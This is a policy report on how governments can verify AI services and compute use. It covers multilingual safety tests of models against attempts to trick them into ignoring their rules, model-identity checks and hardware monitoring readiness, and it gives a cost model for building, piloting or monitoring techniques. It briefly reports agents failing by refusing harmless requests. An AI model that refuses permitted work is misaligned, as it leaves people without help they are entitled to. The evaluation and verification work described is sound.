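A buyer can't assume a model that behaves well in English will also do so in Swahili. Nine governments, including Kenya's, jointly tested two open-weight models in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The test covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. On average, human reviewers judged 85 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 per cent of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English.

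Some large differences don't show up in these averages. When users tried to trick the models in Japanese, Korean or Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on a single type of harm. A Kenyan ministry could learn a lot from testing a few candidate models before choosing one.

The ministry also needs people to read the answers. Vij and colleagues found that an AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 19 per cent of Japanese answers and 15 per cent of Telugu ones. The judge was often too lenient when a model began with a warning and then gave harmful help. Translated questions also caused errors. Canada's institute, which tested Cantonese, found that some questions about misuse no longer made sense under Canadian law. For a clinic, collecting questions from Kenyan nurses would be better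 than translating an American list.

Many public services will also use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested two agents in nine languages on tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Kenya contributed ten of the fraud tasks. The agents passed 46 and 23 per cent of the tasks on average. But an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't use a tool, so a failure didn't always mean harmful behaviour. With 156 tasks per language, sampling error alone is about seven percentage points either way for a pass rate of 35 per cent. A ministry could use such results to rule out a very poor agent, but not to choose between two similar ones.

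Singapore ran both exercises on Moonshot, a free toolkit for testing language models. Moonshot belongs to the same government-backed project as AI Verify, a testing framework that Singapore launched in 2022. AI Verify combines technical tests with questions about how a company manages its systems. Companies can use it to assess themselves, so a supplier's own AI Verify report is another claim for the buyer to check. The results are much better evidence if the ministry or an independent tester runs the tools on the service the ministry is buying.

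### Noticing silent changes

The ministry's test results apply only to the service it tested, so the contract should fix the model version for a set period, require notice of any change, and let the ministry test a new version before it goes live. The notice requirement should also cover changes to the supplier's standing instructions, its filters and any documents the model searches, because these can alter the answers while the weights stay the same.

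With attestation, the ministry would see a new hash as soon as the supplier replaced the weights. Without it, the ministry can repeat the identity test every month and ask a different selection of its own clinic questions each time. The clinic questions are particularly useful because an update often replaces a model with a closely related one, which the identity test may miss.

None of this would keep the service running if the supplier withdrew it. A buyer of the two models that Anthropic suspended in June 2026 could have verified everything and still lost access. The health ministry would be wise to have a second model tested and ready.

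### When it is enough to borrow

Few ministries could do all this for every service they buy, but they can get outside help in several ways. A capable state might also offer verification to others.

| Option | Good enough for | What the state still has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept another state's findings | Properties that don't depend on the country, such as dangerous capabilities | Confirm that its own service uses the version tested | The other state may want to promote its own companies |
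| Share an institute or testers | Methods, tools and languages that several countries need | Test its own services and enforce its own contracts | Sharing staff doesn't give them access to closed models |
| License independent verifiers | Routine checks of many suppliers | Repeat a sample of the verifiers' work | Verifiers may depend on the companies that pay them |
| Act as a go-between for rivals | Checks that rivals want but don't trust each other to run | Run the checks to a standard that both accept | Few states have the access and skill |

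A state that buys AI can more easily rely on another state's finding that a model is dangerous than on a finding that it is safe. If the British institute finds that a model helps people make weapons, Kenya has little need to repeat the test. But if the model passes a test in English, Kenya still doesn't know how it will respond in Swahili. The buyer also has to consider the other state's interests. NIST (2026), the agency that houses the American institute, said the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in international discussions of AI evaluation. A foreign buyer should therefore ask for the institute's methods as well as its conclusions, although the statement doesn't mean that the results are biased.

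Taylor cites FIPS 140, a US standard for encryption products, as a precedent for licensed verifiers. NIST has validated products against it since 1995. Accredited private laboratories test the products, and US and Canadian officials review the results. Buyers can then look for a certificate instead of testing encryption themselves. AI is harder to certify because models change often and nobody has an equally exact standard for acceptable behaviour. Licensing verifiers to check hashes, attestations and deletion records would be much closer to FIPS 140 than licensing them to declare a model safe.

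Who pays the verifiers also matters. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body, funded by the leading AI companies, that would test models they volunteer. Taylor objects that this would put the measurement inside the institutions being measured. He has a stake in the question because he runs a company that develops AI with checkable results, but his point is a good one. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports similar questions about the independence of outside evaluators and the state of their science. A government could reduce this conflict of interest by charging suppliers a fee and assigning the verifiers.

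### What the national institutes share

Sharing has gone furthest in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. The network began in 2024 as a group of AI safety institutes and, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, has since refocused on the science of evaluation.

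The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on good practice, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and keep records. Members also share software and publish papers on unsettled questions. France's institute, for instance, advises evaluators with few resources to first identify which results would change a decision and to start with light tests, an approach that would suit the Kenyan ministry well.

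Members don't share everything. Canada's institute argues for openness about aims and methods, but would withhold sensitive test questions and details of successful attacks on models. Withholding these is sensible because publishing them would help attackers and let developers prepare for the tests, but a buyer then has to take some findings partly on trust.

The joint tests are a good example of shared labour. Singapore ran most of them, and each institute reviewed answers in one to three languages, so Kenya's reviewers could concentrate on Swahili. But the tests evaluate how models behave, and don't verify which model a supplier is using or whether the supplier keeps data. The network's guidance also gives Kenya no right to examine an American company's closed model.

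IFP recommends that the network also take up verification. Its members would work with other countries that have similar institutes, including China, to agree on common techniques and on guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. They would then seek wider adoption through larger international bodies. IFP argues that other countries have to take part because American and Chinese developers both use a lot of computing power abroad. It cites a White House claim that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand. Neither Thailand nor India is a member of the network.

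Joint work could also make the tools easier to trust. IFP acknowledges that foreign governments may trust verification technology less if the US government helped develop it. Ideally, several governments would take part in the research or at least be able to see it, but IFP puts speed first. A buyer state has reason to push for wider participation over speed, because it will find hidden weaknesses more easily during development than after the US has chosen a standard. Kenya could start small by asking the network to publish a shared procedure for checking model identity, and testing it in Swahili.

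### Could a middle power certify for rivals?

In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) sees a more ambitious role for technically capable countries with ties to both the United States and China. If the two powers can't credibly verify each other's AI, such a country could gain influence by running audits, certification and similar procedures for them. Tran argues that trust has to come from these procedures because nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, and both companies and governments have reasons to hide what they know.

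Tran compares this to medicine, where regulators approve drugs without fully understanding how they work. The comparison is helpful, but it also shows that the main difficulty is getting access. A drug regulator can require trial data and samples. A country that wants to certify an American model for China, or a Chinese one for the United States, would need comparable access, which neither superpower has to grant.

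Tran uses South Korea to illustrate delay and hedging. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, but it is also an American ally. It used this position to obtain US waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their Chinese factories. The waivers are evidence of bargaining power over trade, not of an ability to certify AI. By mid-2025, the US was signalling that it might revoke them. South Korea's records of memory sales may be a better basis for a role in verification, because they could be used to cross-check Taiwan's chip production.

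India's strategy is to shape the terms of debate about AI. As host of the 2023 G20 summit, it steered discussion towards development and inclusion. Tran argues that India can translate between countries with different ideas about what AI rules are for. That could help rivals agree on what to verify, but it wouldn't give Indian officials any evidence about a particular model.

Singapore fits the argument best. It works with both superpowers on selected subjects, hosts large data centres and has published AI governance guidelines since 2019. It has also run technical tests with eight other governments, but China's was not among them, and the language test used models that anyone could download. The data-centre operators that Tran names (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) are all American, so physical access in Singapore might reveal much more about the American side than the Chinese side.

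A go-between would also need engineers who can detect cheating, hardware that neither rival can secretly control, and a secure place to work, such as the neutral data centre discussed earlier. Such engineers are scarce everywhere. Beijing could also doubt the neutrality of South Korea and India, because both have joined the US-led Pax Silica.

Tran's three cases support the conclusion that middle powers can win concessions and shape rules while the superpowers compete. Tran doesn't claim to have a full causal theory or say that a central position leads directly to influence. Singapore could test that stronger claim cheaply by inviting one American and one Chinese developer to submit a closed model for the same confidential test. If both agreed, Singapore would have a reason to hire more engineers and build a secure facility. If either refused, Singapore could still sell its testing skills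 to buyers such as Kenya.

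## How ready is each technique?

The techniques range from customer checks that exporters can run today to sealed chip enclosures that exist mainly as designs. To compare them, a government needs a common measure of maturity. NASA, the US Department of Defense and other organisations use technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1 to 9, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Appendix VIII*. In the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels*, level 1 means that researchers have observed the basic principles, and level 4 means that a component works in a laboratory. At level 7, a full-scale prototype works in a "relevant environment", and at level 9, the system is in operation.

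The relevant environment for verification includes someone who is trying to cheat, just as the relevant environment for an aircraft engine includes cold, thin air. If a location check works on a hundred chips whose owners want it to work, it has done well in something like a laboratory test, but nobody knows yet whether it would catch a smuggler.

### Ratings for hardware techniques

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester rates 20 mechanisms on a simpler scale with four steps:

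- deployable now (TRL 7 to 9): a working prototype or a production system exists;
- near-term (TRL 4 to 6): engineering work remains, but no fundamental research;
- needs research (TRL 2 to 3): the idea is plausible, but there is no working prototype;
- speculative (TRL 1): there is a concept without a clear way to build it.

He rates the most advanced publicly documented version of each technique and takes the more cautious view where his sources disagree. Even so, a technique can reach level 7 and count as "deployable now" without anyone using it routinely. The table covers the 13 mechanisms that monitor or verify, and leaves out the seven that enforce rules, such as remote off-switches.

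| Technique | Rating in April 2026 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Deployable now | Each provider sees only its own customers |
| Physical inspection | Deployable now | Takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work | Other heavy computing can look similar |
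| Workload classification | Deployable now with cooperative providers; near-term against evasion | Operators may disguise their work |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can split work between providers |
| Chip location | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research | A determined opponent might fake the location |
| Chip registry | Near-term; analysis of trade data is deployable now | Secure chip identifiers need more study |
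| Attestation | Near-term on commercial hardware; needs research for use against states | Current chips don't resist physical attack |
| Confidential computing to prove what a chip ran | Needs research | Frontier training uses thousands of chips together |
| Proof of training, in which an inspector repeats parts of a recorded training run | Needs research | Existing protocols are not provably secure |
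| On-chip metering of calculations | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Sealed enclosures with a second processor | Needs research | Strong physical security could take several years |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | No prototype, and no agreed way to manage the keys |

Physical inspection gets the top rating because inspectors already know how to enter a building and count equipment, even if they learn little about what the chips compute. Ansari also cites an auditing framework whose most demanding level combines short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception. The framework describes that level as not yet feasible.

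### Why one technique can have two ratings

Some techniques have two ratings because they could do two jobs or face two kinds of opponent. For example, cloud companies already use attestation to reassure customers, and a regulator could build on that. A rival state is a harder opponent because it has the chip and can attack it physically, which current security features were not designed to withstand.

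Workload classification uses signals such as power draw and network traffic to infer whether chips are training a model or doing something else. Ansari rated it deployable with cooperative providers because classifiers had identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. He rated it only near-term against evasion because, as of April 2026, nobody had systematically tested it on operators who disguise their workloads.

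*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes classifiers that were trained on some evasion tactics and tested on others. They averaged 95.2 per cent accuracy on the unfamiliar tactics, and 92.2 per cent when the results included attackers who used the classifier to improve their disguise. Detection was at least 99.6 per cent for jobs that used several chips, which is encouraging because large training runs use thousands. But even the best classifier detected less than 90 per cent of the work in five of the 20 families tested.

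Those classifiers relied on measurements that the chip reports about itself, which an operator could falsify. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) instead measured the power draw of one Nvidia H200 chip from outside. The method separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Gargiulo then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of them, a detector built without examples of that tactic caught at least 99 per cent of the training.

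These results support the near-term rating. The method can work against many disguises, but the researchers chose the attacks themselves, and Gargiulo doesn't present the four tactics as a comprehensive test. A state trying to hide a forbidden training run would presumably try many more tactics.

A highly accurate classifier can still produce many false alarms. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, ten of which are secret training, and the classifier correctly labels 95 per cent of each kind. It will flag nine or ten of the secret jobs and about 50 honest ones, so roughly five out of six alarms will be false. An inspector would need a second method to identify which flagged jobs are secret training.

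Workload classification would be insufficient on its own even if it were ready to use and perfectly accurate. Baker and colleagues treat it as a supplement because it can't fully achieve any of their verification goals. It could reveal that a data centre approved only for inference was training a model, but not that the operator had replaced the approved model with an altered copy.

Readiness also depends on how much security the verifier demands. Ansari argues that hardware used between rival states should reveal tampering, as nuclear safeguards do, but need not prevent it. A state laboratory could open and alter one chip, but doing the same to thousands would be implausibly expensive. The greater danger is a flaw that a state plants during design or manufacture, because every chip from that production run would have it.

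### Treaties need the least mature techniques

According to Ansari, a domestic regulator can verify a lot with cloud records, customer checks and workload classification, because it has legal power over the companies. A treaty body has to convince states that don't trust each other, so Ansari thinks it would need on-chip metering, proof of training and sealed enclosures, which all still need research.

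The mismatch is partial. Ansari also considers physical inspection central to treaty verification, and he rates power monitoring and chip registries highly for that purpose. All three are deployable or near-term, at least in their simpler forms. A treaty limiting how many chips each side has would therefore need less new technology than one limiting what the chips compute.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether a country is keeping to limits on AI research. Some are familiar, such as whistleblowers and search warrants, but others are not ready to implement. Scher and Thiergart note that physical inspections of data centres can often replace technical methods that are not yet feasible. States would then have to accept more intrusion, and getting them to agree may be harder than developing the technology.

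Ansari uses an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop new chip features, which would then take four more years to become widespread. The total is five and a half to eight years, which Ansari gives as six to eight or more. If work had started in April 2026, the features would become widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034.

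Ansari worries that this could be too late. Governments can insist on new chip features only while a few companies in a few countries make all the advanced chips. He suggests this leverage could fade by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones, as China builds its own chip industry and developers learn to spread training over many sites. The fastest schedule would finish just before the earlier date, and the slowest about two years after it.

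These dates are rough because Ansari applies one borrowed estimate to four quite different mechanisms and takes the limits of the window from his own scenarios. The four years for adoption are probably the hardest part to shorten, because faster engineering doesn't make data centres replace their existing chips any sooner.

### Techniques for models in use

Ansari (2026) rates another 20 mechanisms in *Beyond Training*, which monitor, verify or restrict a model while it answers users. He considers 15 deployable now, including records of how many tokens each request used, output filters and limits on how fast a customer can send requests. Two are near-term, including attestation for inference. Zero-knowledge proofs and hardware-backed certificates for individual answers need research, and measuring the energy behind each answer is speculative.

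This list looks far more mature than the hardware list, but "deployable" has a weaker meaning here. It means only that a major provider has the underlying commercial technology in production, not that a verifier could rely on it. For example, reporting capability test results counts as deployable because cloud companies offer tools for it. None of them signs the results cryptographically, so an outsider still has to take the provider's word for them.

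Power monitoring has the highest rating in the April study and the lowest in the September study. An electricity meter can easily show that a building is using a lot of power, but no provider in Ansari's evidence reports the energy used for a single answer.

Ansari then assesses how well each of the 20 mechanisms would work against different opponents. For a state that buys AI, the most relevant opponent is the company running the service. He judges nine mechanisms adequate against a company with few resources, two against a moderately capable one (attestation and signed records of an AI agent's tool use), and none against a state. Most of the other mechanisms depend on the provider's own meters and filters, which a state could avoid by running the model on its own computers.

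A health ministry dealing with an ordinary supplier can therefore get some use from these mechanisms, but a treaty body can't rely on them. Even the ministry should look first at attestation, because a large AI company would be a well-resourced opponent.

### Why other researchers expect different timetables

Harack and colleagues judge whole agreements instead of individual techniques. Their July 2025 report compares what states could verify then with what they could verify after five years of serious effort.

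| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate possible misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate possible misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
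| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Resource-sharing agreements are relatively easy to verify because they resemble earlier agreements, such as those on civilian nuclear energy, and because states that pool resources can normally see how the joint institution uses them. Agreements on weapons are hard to verify because weapons are mobile and secret, so technical progress would help only a little.

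Harack and colleagues' estimate for data centres is more optimistic than Ansari's six to eight years or more, though they assumed difficult conditions. They assumed that developers could spread training over many small data centres, that algorithms might improve quickly, that militaries and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too.

The main reason for the difference is that neither of their two routes needs new chips. One uses the confidential computing features that some AI chips already have. The other puts verification devices into the network. They think engineers might design, build and deploy these devices after as little as several months of focused work. Ansari's list has no separate entry for network taps. The closest entry is the sealed enclosure, which he rates as needing research.

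*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes existing security features, including Nvidia's confidential computing, as insufficient for observing chip use when the opponent is well resourced. It proposes giving a chip timed calculations and memory tests, whose results change when the chip is busy with other work. These tests could roughly indicate how hard the chip is working, but not which model it is running.

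Network taps have progressed more slowly than "several months" might suggest, though perhaps only because few people work on them. In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues published a schematic design for a tap that both sides could trust. In November, Xia and colleagues noted that a recent plan for verifying frontier training still lists taps that run at the network's full speed as an open problem.

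Baker and colleagues give no dates. They list the problems that researchers would have to solve before states could trust the technical layers:

- For chip features, a verifier needs to establish which code, model and data a chip used even if the operator tries to hide them. It also needs a way to check that the manufactured chip matches its published design, and leading companies have to adopt the new features.
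- For network taps, engineers need suitable devices and a method for proving from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job. Both sides also need small computer clusters that they can secure together.
- For sensors, researchers need to detect code and data built to fool a re-run. They must also predict how efficiently a job should run and how much power it should draw, and protect the equipment against tampering.

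Baker and colleagues expect that determined operators could get around the technical layers until there is substantial progress on these problems. In 2025 they found that most of the problems were receiving little or no work, because computer security researchers usually trust at least the chip designer or the cloud company, whereas a treaty verifier may be able to trust neither. This is compatible with the Oxford forecast, which depends on five years of serious effort. With perhaps 50 people in the whole field in 2026, it is doubtful that those five years have begun. A government should probably count them from when large funding arrives, not from July 2025.

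The two reports disagree more about whistleblowers and interviews. Baker and colleagues think that a full whistleblower or interview programme could in principle verify compliance on its own. Harack and colleagues think such programmes are quick to set up but too unreliable to be the only way of verifying an agreement. The more cautious view seems better for a treaty, because a state can choose a few loyal people to carry out a violation and watch them closely. This is less of a concern for a domestic regulator, since few companies can control their employees so tightly.

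### How far to trust the ratings

Ansari bases his ratings on published documents, and he acknowledges that chip companies and intelligence agencies may have secret work that is more advanced. The evidence can also be limited. For the September study, he checked that each commercial feature appeared in the provider's documentation but didn't read all of the documentation. He searched Amazon's guide, which is roughly 4,800 pages long, by keyword.

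Ansari made the April ratings alone. For the later study, a second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, chosen at random, in June 2026 and agreed with him on five. They disagreed on signed records of tool use and on monitoring a model's written reasoning, both of which Ansari rated deployable and the second rater rated near-term.

Agreement on five out of seven, or 71.4 per cent, sounds good, but some of it could be luck. Given how often each person used each rating, they would have agreed about 38.8 per cent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

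κ = (0.714 − 0.388) ÷ (1 − 0.388) = 0.53

That is moderate agreement. Ansari prefers a version that treats one-step disagreements as minor, which gives 0.74, or substantial agreement. With only seven mechanisms, changing one rating would move that figure by about 0.13.

The direction of the disagreements may matter more than the score. The second rater downgraded two of the five sampled mechanisms that Ansari had called deployable. At that rate, only nine of his 15 deployable mechanisms would keep that rating. The sample is far too small to rely on that number, but the downgrades suggest treating Ansari's count of "deployable now" mechanisms as the high end of a range. The second rater also worked from Ansari's descriptions, so the check tested whether two people apply the scale alike, not whether the descriptions are right. Nobody repeated Ansari's ratings of how well the mechanisms withstand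 different opponents.

Formal readiness assessments are more demanding than Ansari's. GAO's *TRA Guide* sets out a five-step process, and in US defence projects an independent team of specialists normally does the assessment. Ansari's ratings, made without such a team, are a useful first sort of a confusing field, but they are too weak as evidence to justify a large purchase.

The ratings also go out of date quickly. Two tests of workload classification against evasion appeared within five months of the April ratings. Readiness can fall too. The September study cites OpenAI's evaluation platform as evidence that test reporting is deployable, but OpenAI had scheduled the platform to close on 30 November 2026.

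A mature technique may prove less than its buyer assumes. Xia and colleagues point out that a provider could choose a large model's weights so that it does only the work of a much smaller one. A zero-knowledge proof would still confirm that the computation was correct, and a customer who had paid for a large model would not know the difference. Readiness levels don't capture this problem or show whether a country has the laws and staff to use a technique. A government could ask a few engineers to re-rate only the techniques it might adopt, for the exact claim it wants to check and the opponent it expects.

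## How do position, use and readiness lead to a decision to build, pilot or monitor?

A government has to consider its position and needs as well as each technique's readiness rating. Physical inspection is mature, but it is useless to a country with no right to enter the building. A technique that still needs engineering may be worth a trial if the country badly needs the evidence. Nuclear inspectors and defence planners make similar choices, and some of their methods carry over to AI.

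### How other fields sort technologies

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has one of the most explicit methods. Moussa, Solodov and Horowitz (2021), in *Prioritization of Emerging Technologies as Impacting the Field of International Nuclear Safeguards*, explain how Sandia ranks new technologies for safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries are diverting civilian nuclear material. The analysts:

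1. list specific applications, such as software that analyses surveillance video, instead of broad fields such as AI;
2. list criteria, which cover ways a technology could strengthen inspections and ways it could undermine them;
3. write a short scenario for each combination of application and criterion;
4. ask experts how likely each scenario is and how much it would matter, each on a four-step scale, and convert the two answers into a score;
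5. average the scores for strengthening and undermining separately, and plot each application on a chart with the two averages as its axes.

Moussa and colleagues give a worked example that they don't intend for real decisions. In it, video analysis scored 9 for strengthening inspections and 0 for undermining them, while counterfeit goods made by 3D printing scored 0 for strengthening inspections and 8 for undermining them.

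Averages can hide the most important score. Printing unusual parts in small numbers scored 10 for helping a state misuse a nuclear facility and 0 for interfering with inspectors, so its average was 5. If a government averaged its scores for AI verification techniques, one that it badly needed but had no legal right to use might end up in the middle of the list. The government would do better to rule that technique out until the law changes.

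The scores also depend on the experts' opinions. Sandia tried to reduce this problem by consulting people from diverse backgrounds, but all of them had worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so they may share blind spots.

*A Technology Assessment Methodology for Arms Control* (Laurie, Schofield and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, starts by defining use cases within a plan for verified dismantlement, then examines where three measuring techniques would run into difficulty. It assesses an immature technique as if engineers had already made a good product from it. This keeps usefulness separate from readiness, so that a technique isn't penalised twice for being new.

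The British government also has a scheme for deciding where a capability should come from, introduced in its 2021 review of security and foreign policy. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Own-collaborate-access framework* defines the three options. The UK can own a technology by leading its development from discovery to large-scale manufacture, collaborate by making a unique contribution to joint work, or get access through deals and relationships. The choice depends on how much control the UK needs for its security, whether it could realistically develop the capability from what it has now, and how much economic and public value that would bring.

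The scheme doesn't make the decisions easy. The Foundation for Science and Technology's *Strategic Advantage through Science and Technology* calls them extremely complex, and says that advocates of particular technologies used to compete to get theirs onto earlier lists of critical ones. Choosing whether to own, collaborate on or get access to a capability settles where it comes from, but a government must also decide how much to commit now, which is the choice between building, piloting and monitoring. For example, it could run a pilot alone or with an ally.

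A few researchers have sorted AI verification techniques. Scher groups 28 ways of checking limits on AI research by what they target, such as covert projects or declared AI companies, and ranks the methods in each group by an informal comparison of costs and benefits. Whistleblowers rank first for covert projects, and AI-assisted code review ranks first for declared companies. Scher and Thiergart sort techniques by policy goal and estimate how feasible each one is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* matches techniques to four settings: domestic regulation, agreements between two states, wider treaties and industry self-regulation. These lists help a ministry find candidates, but it still has to work out which ones its own country could use.

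### A procedure in seven steps

The procedure below is an original synthesis. It takes its use cases from the British and Swedish method, its search for outside supply from the own-collaborate-access scheme and its reopening events from nuclear technology forecasting, and it adds the tests of position. Each part has a precedent, but no government has tried the combination.

Consider an imaginary country that hosts two large American-owned data centres, buys AI services for its hospitals and makes no chips.

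1. **Profile the position.** Officials apply the tests of territory, legal reach, inspection and replaceability to each link in the supply chain, and note the law or contract behind every power they claim. In this country, inspectors may enter the data centres and install sensors, but the government can't make an American company redesign its chips.

2. **List the uses.** Each entry states the claim, who makes it and which decision depends on the answer. "Check the data centres" is too vague. "No tenant is secretly training a model on chips that the operator declared for inference" is specific enough, especially if the country's chip imports depend on it. Starting with claims also gives advocates of a favourite technology less influence over the list.

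3. **Strike out uses for which the country can't obtain evidence.** The obstacle may be legal, physical or technical. For instance, Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight high-end chips for about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A ban on small experiments therefore can't rest on observation of compute use. If the country has no other source, such as whistleblowers, it should strike out the use.

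4. **Rate need and readiness separately.** Need depends on how much harm an undetected false claim would do, how soon the government must know the answer, and how many other checks rely on this one. Ansari gives that last reason for turning existing verification tools into products before inventing new ones, since several other mechanisms build on one of them. The readiness rating should be for the exact claim and the expected opponent.

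5. **Check whether an ally can supply the capability.** Officials should ask whether the ally would share its methods, whether its findings apply locally and whether it would keep helping during a dispute. A small contribution can be enough to join an ally's work. The UK government (2010) describes how Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, began a technical exchange with Britain on nuclear arms control verification in late 2006. Representatives of four Norwegian laboratories met their British counterparts early the next year.

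6. **Assign a category.** The government builds if the need is high, the technique works against the expected opponent and no ally can fill the gap. It pilots if the need is high but nobody knows whether the technique would work, and a trial could settle the question for much less than the cost of building. It monitors if there is nothing to try yet, if others are likely to produce the answer soon enough, or if an ally already supplies the capability.

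7. **Name the events that would change the category.** Someone has to be responsible for noticing them.

The table gives possible results for the imaginary country.

| Claim and technique | Need | Readiness | Outside supply | Category | Event that reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals get the open-weight model they pay for: statistical tests of its answers | High, now | Works on commercial services | Methods, but not checks of local contracts | Build | The supplier switches to a closed model |
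| No tenant disguises training as inference: power sensors and workload classification | High, because chip imports depend on it | Promising, with few tests against evasion | Partial | Pilot | Independent testers repeatedly fool the classifier |
| Imported chips are still in the country: delay measurements | Medium | Near-term | The exporting state | Monitor, and use the exporter's results | The exporter stops sharing results |
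| Chips stay within an agreed number of calculations: on-chip metering | Low without a treaty | Needs research | None yet | Monitor | A working prototype appears, or treaty talks begin |
| Nobody runs small forbidden experiments | High | No reliable way to find the clusters | None | Struck out | A new source of evidence appears |

In the third step, officials should keep a use on the list if they could easily get the power it requires, rather than strike it out because they lack that power today. For example, if a short amendment to a planning law would let inspectors enter data centres, the government should count passing the amendment as part of the work of building the capability.

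The reopening events need as much care as the ratings. BASIC's *Mapping the Influence* (2024) is a good model. For each technology trend, it describes how the technology could affect nuclear arms control, how large the effect might be at its peak, what the outlook is, and which indicators would suggest rapid progress. It mostly avoids dates because dates change. A government monitoring on-chip metering could likewise reopen its decision once an outside laboratory has tested a prototype, instead of scheduling a review for 2029.

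Indicators are useful only if someone watches them. The IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop* describes how the agency's staff meet outside experts and observers from supporting countries, and how the agency uses the results to update its list of priority capabilities. *Technology Foresight and nuclear test verification* (Noack, Gaya-Piqué and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar foresight programme run by the organisation preparing to police the nuclear test ban. A small ministry could send one engineer to such meetings and review its list once a year. The UK government plans to review its critical technologies annually, but sets a high bar for major changes because it also needs to plan for the long term. The same caution is sensible for capabilities a government is already building. Techniques it is only monitoring can change category more easily, because it has not hired staff or bought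 equipment for them.

### Putting numbers on the choice

Officials can use a simple calculation when the choice of category is close. All the figures in the main example are illustrative. They could be millions of pounds, but they are not estimates for any real technique. The calculation needs five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the technique works for this claim against this opponent;
- *V* is its value to the state if it works;
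- *C* is the cost of building it;
- *k* is the cost of a pilot that reveals whether it works;
- *d* is the share of the value, after building costs, that the state keeps if it waits for others' results.

The expected value of each category is then:

building now = pV − C

piloting = p(V − C) − k

monitoring = dp(V − C)

A state that builds now pays the full cost even if the technique fails. A state that pilots pays for the trial and builds only if it succeeds. A state that monitors pays for neither a trial nor a failed build, but it gets the capability later, perhaps in a form designed for someone else. The formulas assume that V is greater than C. If it isn't, the state shouldn't build even a technique that works.

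With C = 10, k = 1 and d = 0.7, the results are:

| Value and chance of success | Build | Pilot | Monitor | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = 18, p = 0.5 | −1 | 3 | 2.8 | Pilot |
| V = 12, p = 0.5 | −4 | 0 | 0.7 | Monitor |
| V = 18, p = 0.95 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 5.3 | Build |

Two states can therefore look at the same technique, agree completely about its chances and still make different choices, because one needs it more.

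Building beats piloting when

pV − C > p(V − C) − k.

The term pV appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

(1 − p)C < k.

The left side is the money a state can expect to waste by building something that fails. If that is less than the price of the pilot, the pilot isn't worth running. With C = 10 and k = 1, the state should build straight away only if it is more than 90 per cent sure of success. V doesn't appear in the rule, so even a very important capability deserves a pilot if its success is uncertain.

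Piloting beats monitoring when

(1 − d)p(V − C) > k.

The state with V = 18 should therefore monitor if the chance of success, p, is below about 42 per cent, pilot if it is between 42 and 90 per cent, and build if it is above 90 per cent. At these prices, the state with V = 12 should never pilot alone, but should wait until others' results raise p above about 94 per cent and then build.

Real pilots may cost more than a tenth of the full system. IFP reports RAND estimates that a highly secure data centre would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept and $277–345 million at full scale, which puts the proof of concept at 11–18 per cent of the full cost. By the rule above, a government should skip the proof of concept only if it were at least 82 to 89 per cent confident, depending on the exact costs. These facilities would protect model weights from theft, so the ratio for a verification system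 could be quite different.

The simple rule also leaves out the time a pilot takes. Suppose the delay would reduce the technique's value to the state by 3 if it works, for example because a treaty begins without good checks. Piloting is then worth p(V − 3 − C) − k. With V = 18 and p = 0.8, building gives 4.4 and piloting gives 3. Without the delay, piloting would be the better choice, at 5.4. A government therefore has good reason to skip a pilot when the need is urgent, but not merely because the technique is important.

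The result is sensitive to d, which is probably the hardest quantity to estimate. In the example with V = 18 and p = 0.5, piloting is better by only 0.2, and raising d from 0.7 to 0.75 produces a tie. Officials should try several plausible values of d. If the best choice keeps changing, the options are close, and officials can decide on other grounds, such as whether the pilot would train useful staff.

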